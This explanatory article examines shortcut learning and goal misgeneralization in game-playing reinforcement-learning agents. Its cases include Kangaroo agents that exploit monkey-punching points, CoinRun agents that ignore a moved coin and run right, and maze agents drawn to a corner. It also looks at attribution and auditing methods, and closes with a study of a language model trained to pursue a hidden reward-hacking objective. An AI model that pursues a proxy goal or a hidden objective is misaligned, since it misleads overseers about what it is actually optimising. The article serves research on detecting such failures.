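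A bigger problem is that some of the changes remove ways to score. In River Raid, the player flies a jet over a river and normally earns points by shooting, but in the altered version the jet can fire only when an obstacle is unavoidable. An agent that had been scoring 17,000 points, mostly by shooting, might lose much of its score even if it played the new version as well as anyone could, while a person who scored modestly to begin with may lose little. Removing the enemies from Seaquest causes the same problem. C51 dropped from about 124,000 points to zero there, which still shows that it didn't use whatever ways of scoring remained. But IMPALA's 1,656 points in River Raid can't be judged without knowing what a strong player would score under the new rule.

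### Kangaroo: punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey at the top left of the screen. Monkeys come to punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points for punching monkeys, for collecting fruit and for reaching the joey.

The agents score well in the normal game, from 6,244 for IMPALA to 14,269 for i-DQN, but they do it by punching monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, the way up is safe, but the best of the six pixel agents scored 81, and PPO and IMPALA scored 0.

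The first of two separate faults here is in the reward. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so the agent is using an exploit, not misreading the screen. Training may have made the exploit even more attractive, because a punch counted as much as a rescue if every reward was reduced to its sign. Suppose a monkey arrives every 50 decisions and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying put and punching each one is then worth about 1.5 in discounted reward, while rescuing the joey 300 decisions away is worth about 0.05, so training favors an agent that ignores the joey.

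The second fault appears only when the monkeys are gone. Punching then scores no points, but rescuing the joey still scores, so an agent that knew the way up would go to the joey even if it preferred punching monkeys. These agents don't go to the joey. Their training gave them little reason to learn the route, and because their weights are fixed, they can't learn during play that punching no longer scores.

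An unfamiliar picture is a weak explanation here, because monkeys come and go in the normal game and the agents should have encountered many moments without one. A long spell without monkeys is new, but the network's input is only four frames, too few to show how long the spell has lasted.

The two faults need different remedies. Removing the points for punching, or penalising it, would correct the reward. Training the agent in games without monkeys would teach it what to do when there is nothing to punch. A researcher could also test how much of the route an existing agent knows by starting it a few steps from the joey, first with monkeys and then without. If it reaches the joey only when there are no monkeys, the preference for punching is the main obstacle. If it wanders in both cases, it never learned what the joey is worth.

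JAXtari makes some of these experiments possible because it can penalise punching and move the ladders. Moving the ladders would show whether a repaired agent follows them or has memorised a path. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained in their rewritten Kangaroo learn the same shortcut as those trained in the original, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on details of the old software.

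### Shortcut or unfamiliar picture?

Changes of colour are where the argument from easier games is most open to doubt. A person sees at once that a red boxer is still a boxer. The networks see only shades of grey, in which quite different colours can look the same. By a common formula,

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue,

a pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both come out at 76. Painting something red could therefore make it blend into its surroundings for the agent while it stands out for a person. The human scores can't rule this out, because people weren't playing from the grey picture.

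In Breakout, the effect of a colour change depends on more than the number of pixels altered. Red bricks change a large part of the screen, yet the deep Q-network scored 144 with them, compared with 123 normally. Its score fell to 4 when the paddle and ball, which are much smaller, were red. Recoloured bricks had sometimes badly hurt the deep Q-networks that Beylier and colleagues tested, but this one evidently depends on the brightness of the ball and paddle. The agent attends to the objects a good player watches but can't recognise them in another shade, so the result gives no reason to suspect a spurious cue.

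Relying on the ball's colour is a shortcut in the broad sense, because the colour is incidental to the game. It is a different failing from following the enemy paddle, where the agent has learned the wrong relation between objects, and repainting the ball does not test for that.

Delfosse and colleagues changed the mountains in Star Gunner in two ways. Removing them cut i-DQN's score from 55,411 to 9,726, while stopping them from moving left it at 53,965. If i-DQN had been using the mountains to judge its own movement, freezing them should have hurt its score as well. It seems to need only their presence on screen, so the drop after their removal fits an unfamiliar background better than the loss of a navigation cue. IMPALA, the deep Q-network and M-DQN lost little or nothing in either version.

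Small shifts in position are harder to interpret. People often don't notice when the shields in Space Invaders move one pixel to the right, which is about half a pixel (84/160) on the agent's shrunken picture. After this shift, PPO, IMPALA and i-DQN played about as well as before, while the deep Q-network's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. But its scores vary a lot from game to game, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two results are only three points apart. After a shift of three pixels, or about 1.6 on the agent's picture, the deep Q-network, M-DQN and i-DQN all lost more than two-thirds of their scores.

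These agents might have learned to shoot from particular places beside the shields, so that a shifted shield blocks shots that used to get through. Or the new picture might disrupt the network in some other way. A programmer could test the first explanation by moving the shields in the game but not in the agent's picture, and the second by moving them only in the picture. The agents should fail the test for whichever explanation is correct.

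The stopped cars in Freeway suggest another explanation. The player guides a chicken across a road, and a good player waits for a car to pass. If the car never moves and the picture stays the same, a network without memory keeps waiting, much as the Breakout agent never pressed the fire button. Only about one action in 1,000 was random during these tests, too few to get the chicken moving again quickly. PPO, C51 and M-DQN scored between 0 and 8 with all the cars stopped, but between 34 and 40 in another version that stopped the cars at the edge. They can evidently cross a road without moving traffic, so their failure depends on where the cars stand. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first version and 11 in the second.

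### Unintended differences and relative positions

Some agents fail after unintended changes to a game. Delfosse and colleagues designed JAXtari to pose the same tasks as the original games, but they say agents can't simply move from one to the other because small differences in the software or random numbers are enough to disrupt their play. They still interpret the drops in performance on deliberately altered games as evidence of shortcuts. Across 15 JAXtari games and a wider range of deliberate changes than before, PPO agents usually did worse and only rarely better.

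If accidental differences can ruin an agent's play, a drop in performance after a deliberate change should be compared with a baseline. A researcher could make several changes that have no bearing on play, such as moving the score display by a pixel, and measure how much each lowers the same agent's performance. If freezing the enemy in Pong lowers performance much more than any of these, the enemy's behaviour probably matters in itself. If moving the score display lowers it just as much, the agent is fragile in general and the result doesn't show what it relied on.

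*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another recent paper from Darmstadt, suggests that much of the fragility of object-based agents comes from how they receive positions. These agents usually get each object's screen coordinates. In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player therefore has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues instead subtracted the player's position and velocity from each object's, so two scenes that differ only by a shift of everything on the screen give the agent the same input.

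They trained agents on 13 Atari games with five random starts each. Giving the same network relative positions instead of ordinary ones raised the average score in the normal games from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. On the HackAtari versions, scores fell by 30 per cent for agents with ordinary positions and by only 4 per cent for those with relative positions. SCoBots, which had the smallest fall in the 2025 study, also use relations such as the distance between two objects.

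These percentages aren't comparable with those of 2025, because Derstroff and colleagues measure a different quantity:

retained share = (altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

The agent in the earlier example, whose score fell from 1,000 points to 400, has lost 60 per cent if the lowest possible score is zero. By the 2025 formula it has lost 83 per cent, because a random player would have scored 250 of those 400 points.

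Relative positions also keep every object in the input, so a Pong agent that knows how far the enemy paddle is above its own can follow the enemy paddle as easily as before. The study's averages cover only the middle half of the results, so an agent could fail completely in one altered game without affecting them.

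## CoinRun: could a proxy goal be seen before the agent is used?

When an agent's score collapses in an altered Atari game, we often can't tell whether the agent is pursuing a different goal or can no longer play well. The difference is clearer in CoinRun, a platform game written for research. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program therefore generates the layout of each level, but the coin is always at the end.

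An agent can therefore earn the full reward by pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to find out which goal their agent had learned, and the agent ran past it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one. Kangaroo awarded points for punching monkeys, but CoinRun's scoring had no such flaw.

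A year earlier, another team had used attribution to examine a CoinRun agent closely, so we can compare what they found with what the agent did once the coin moved.

### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with PPO on 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps. Its network receives one frame at a time and has no memory. They then put the agent in new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles and went to the far right. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but generally ignored it.

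The researchers distinguish two ways of failing. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that misses the coin but reaches the end has competently pursued the wrong goal. They say an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents the goal anywhere. In 2022 they published an extended version titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and "goal misgeneralization" is now the usual name for the problem.

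They also trained agents in games that placed the coin at random 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test, and 2 per cent was enough to cut such failures to roughly a third. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the original experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and got the same result. They then spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level.

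The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it pursues them, because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right. Chance can't explain the gap over that many levels, but the agent may simply have survived longer than the program. Armstrong and colleagues also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

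These figures help explain why nobody would notice the proxy goal from the score. If the coin never moves during training, an agent that only runs right scores the same as one that seeks the coin. Suppose instead that the coin is in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, and the agent that only runs right picks it up in 55.5 per cent of those. It then loses 44.5 per cent of the reward in 2 per cent of the levels, or about 0.9 per cent overall. A difference this small can still affect training over 200 million steps, but a person comparing average scores could easily mistake it for ordinary clumsiness.

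### What attribution had already found

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. They wanted to know which objects affected the critic's estimate of future reward. Because the coin is the only reward, this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

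They traced the estimate back to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, because features in that layer tended to correspond to whole objects. Their method, integrated gradients, raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and records how strongly the estimate V responds to each one along the way:

contribution of activation a(i) = a(i) × average of ∂V/∂a(i) along the way

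The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for a layer of zeros. A second program combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features, and the researchers named each feature after the parts of the screen that activated it most. They found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and enemies or the agent moving right. Coins usually raised the estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

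The features also helped them explain mistakes. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. It once fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the agent, crouching in front of a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect play.

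To check their reading, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. If v is the direction of that feature among the channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. If their reading was right, an agent blinded to buzzsaws should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the share it failed because of each hazard:

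| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible in the game | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both edits mainly had the predicted effect. The extra collisions with enemies moving right probably happened because enemies can turn round. But the blinding was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 points, while the edit raised it by about 12, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

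This is much better evidence than most saliency studies offer, but it concerns hazards, and Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for the coin. If an agent blinded to the coin had finished the levels as often as before, that would have been a warning that it didn't need to see the coin. Making the coin invisible in the game would have been simpler and would have avoided the problem of incomplete blinding. Neither test would have been conclusive, since an agent that pursued coins might also run to where they had always been.

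The agent's success in new levels did not reveal a proxy goal either. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, and these agents completed about 99.3 per cent of levels they had never seen, but those levels also had the coin at the end.

### Attribution after the coin moved

The agent that Hilton and colleagues had inspected had the same proxy goal. The team that discovered the problem tested this published agent in levels where the coin had been moved, and it ran to the end unless it happened to hit the coin. Its attribution maps had nevertheless shown the coin as favorable.

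The team then applied the same attribution tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no single feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. These results are suggestive, but the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version that looks slightly different, so the coin's position was not the only change. The team had also selected a new set of features from the altered levels, so a coin feature might have been missing only because it now contributed less than others.

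For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues computed ordinary gradient maps for their own agent's critic, in both normal and altered levels. The wall at the end of the level was at least as prominent as the coin. They looked only at the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, which often made little sense. For example, buzzsaws sometimes seemed to have a positive effect. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

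Researchers used attribution to compare the coin with the end of the level only after the agent's behaviour had exposed the problem, and the maps were inconclusive. A direct comparison by Koch and colleagues was clearer. They averaged the critic's estimate over 950 pictures from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

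This shows what the critic responds to, but the actor chooses the moves. To compare the two, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. They reasoned that an actor with the same goal as the critic would therefore stay at the wall or return to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

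The second conclusion is well supported, but the test is weaker evidence of a conflict between actor and critic than they suggest. A high estimate at the wall means that in training a reward usually followed soon after, and it followed because the agent kept going. Every training level ended at the coin, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop or turn back, and it may be repeating the move that always worked.

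In either case, even a perfectly accurate map of the critic would have been misleading, because it would have highlighted the wall. Maps of the actor might not have helped much, since "right" is a direction and doesn't correspond to any particular pixels. An actor that always moves right unless something is in the way could produce a map showing only the obstacles, and we would hope to see the same map from an agent on its way to a coin.

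### Why importance doesn't show pursuit

Hilton and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and they mentioned this while discussing why some contributions have an unexpected sign. In their example, the estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view. The network can add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both give the right total in training.

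A good attribution method would distinguish these two networks, because the contributions differ. But it can also give the same map for networks that would respond differently to a moved coin. Let c be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define w the same way for the wall. One network computes V = c × w, which is nonzero only when both are in view. Another computes V = 0.5(c + w), so either one raises V on its own. When both are in view, V is 1 in each network, and integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to the coin and 0.5 to the wall. If the coin then appears without the wall, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. If the coin and wall always came into view together in normal training levels, no such map from those levels would distinguish the networks.

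Even a saliency map that correctly gave all the importance to the coin would be as ambiguous as the highlighted buoy in the boat example, because the network might use the coin only as a sign that the end of the level is near.

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network of a maze agent from this project and tested what they found. They also studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork where the routes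 separated. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, so it seems to have had two aims and to have chosen between them according to the maze.

Mini and colleagues examined one layer's 128 channels and found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. To check, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network must have tracked it too.

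Someone who had found only these 11 channels could easily have concluded that the agent was looking for cheese. That would have been correct for most of these mazes but wrong for more than a quarter. A network can clearly represent the intended goal and use that representation to steer, yet sometimes pursue something else.

### A series of checks, and their costs

Before using an agent, developers could start by listing everything that coincides with the reward in training. For CoinRun, the list would include the coin, the long wall, the right-hand end of the level and moving right. Such a list should also include anything the agent uses to get the reward. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed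 only half of them.

Making the list mainly takes the time of someone who knows the game well, and a program can do part of the work. Armstrong and colleagues describe a method that compares training levels with new, unrewarded ones and proposes two possible goals. For CoinRun, it proposed reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person chose between them from two pictures, and the agent trained further on the chosen goal. The agent then got the coin in 71.7 per cent of altered levels. The result is promising, but the method is proprietary and the paper comes from the company that owns it.

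Few people would think to list some possible goals, such as "visible in the green channel" of an image. In one of the maze experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as if colour mattered more to them than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. When they offered a green line instead of the red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green ones. The agents' choices depended largely on which of these two channels they had learned to use, and that varied with the random start of training.

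Maps can then help decide which items on the list to test first. A gradient map takes little more computation than running the network, and Hilton and colleagues' method takes about ten gradient calculations per picture, plus a few thousand pictures to find the features. The greater demand is on people's time, and their judgements vary. When two researchers rated the same features of an agent trained on only 100 levels, one found 52.5 per cent of them interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Some methods fail altogether. When Hilton and colleagues tried to generate pictures that would strongly activate a given feature, they got clouds of colour. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites their work as evidence that methods for interpreting vision often fail on such agents.

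A program can save time by sorting the maps into groups, as in Video Pinball, but the experiments with planted cues suggest that people overlook cues they aren't expecting. Maps are therefore a poor reason to rule out a possible cue. The inspector should also make maps for both the actor and the critic, which roughly doubles the work.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that features become easy to interpret only where training is varied, though they call this idea highly unproven. The layouts of their levels varied, and they found clear features for the objects in them. When they trained on only 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained. If they are right, features will be hardest to interpret where a proxy goal is most likely, because a proxy goal depends on something that never varied in training.

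Before changing the game, the inspector should write down what each candidate goal predicts. An agent that pursues the coin should turn back for one it has passed. An agent that pursues the wall should stop there, and one that only moves right should pass through a permeable wall. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a different kind of prediction, that an agent running right in order to get the coin should behave differently when it is guaranteed the coin anyway. Writing predictions down takes little effort and prevents the inspector from fitting an explanation to whatever result appears.

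Separating the features takes more work, because it requires being able to change the game. Moving a coin takes a small change to a program, while the Darmstadt group had to edit the console's memory or rewrite whole Atari games. The altered game must also be fair to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects before comparing them. Outside games, separating features that always occur together may be expensive, dangerous or impossible.

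The last step is to measure the agent's behaviour. A tester would need roughly 3,000 levels for each rate to reliably distinguish a 59 per cent success rate from a 55.5 per cent one. An invisible object gives a better baseline. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put one in their mazes, and an agent heading for the yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. A tester could do the same in CoinRun by comparing how often an agent touches a visible coin and an invisible one in the same place.

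The tester also has to separate wrong goals from simple failures. For CoinRun, counting deaths and arrivals at the end was enough. Koch and colleagues' 2022 version tests a more formal measure on computer-generated paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. It estimates the probability that a path was made by something heading for a particular square, rather than by something reacting by fixed rules to whatever was in front of it. That probability was 0.9999 for paths that led competently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. Koch and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are possible.

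Running a trained agent takes little computing compared with training one, which took Koch and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor. To check whether a particular agent is safe to use, a tester needs only that agent. Testing a claim about a training method requires many agents, because the goal can change with the random start. At 30 hours each, 100 agents would take 3,000 hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified their maze, which cut the time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent and let them train 512 agents that differed only in their random start. All of them trained on a white line, and just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester would need about 1,500 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 500 training runs.

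A designer who can separate the features can also train the agent on the altered levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests how to do this when such levels are rare. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so in the earlier example an agent that ignores the coin loses only 0.9 per cent. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs past a reachable coin has the largest possible regret in that level, so training to reduce the worst regret concentrates on levels that separate the coin from the end. In simple grid worlds, this training was better at preventing proxy goals than training on randomly chosen levels, although it did not always find the best solution. The training program must still be able to produce levels with the coin somewhere else.

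### Recent searches for unintended goals

At least one recent study found a problem by inspecting the policy and then confirmed it by changing the game. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policy is a decision tree that a person can read directly. One of them reliably solved a small grid world in which it had to reach a goal without touching lava. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that particular layout but not to find the goal, and the agent got stuck in tests when the goal and the lava were moved. Getting stuck is a failure of capability by Koch and colleagues' distinction, so the example doesn't show that reading a tree would expose a proxy goal that an agent pursues competently. This approach also requires a policy small enough to read, as did the discovery of the enemy-paddle shortcut in Pong.

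Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goals from its training history without looking inside the network. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some of them with a second goal after the first, then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For a set of 108 agents, the researchers gave each object a score such that

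probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and agents often continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second.

Brown and Young's model represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. For CoinRun, a designer might use such a model to predict, before training an agent, that "right" is easier to learn than "coin". But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that two agents with the same history can develop different preferences. At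 best, such a model can estimate how likely each preference is, so the designer still has to test the agent itself.

Language models are harder to inspect than game agents, since nobody can list all the situations they will meet or the goals they might have learned. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of what happens inside networks come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Still, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed a flawed scoring system would reward, then asked four teams who knew nothing about this training to investigate it. Three teams, which between them examined the model's internal features, behaviour and training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth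 team could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find it.

This was a blind test, which the work on CoinRun never included. It suggests that access to the network and its training data can help. The result doesn't show how much the internal features contributed on their own, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find. The people who inspected the first CoinRun agent had no such hint, and they were examining an agent that reached the coin in nearly every level.
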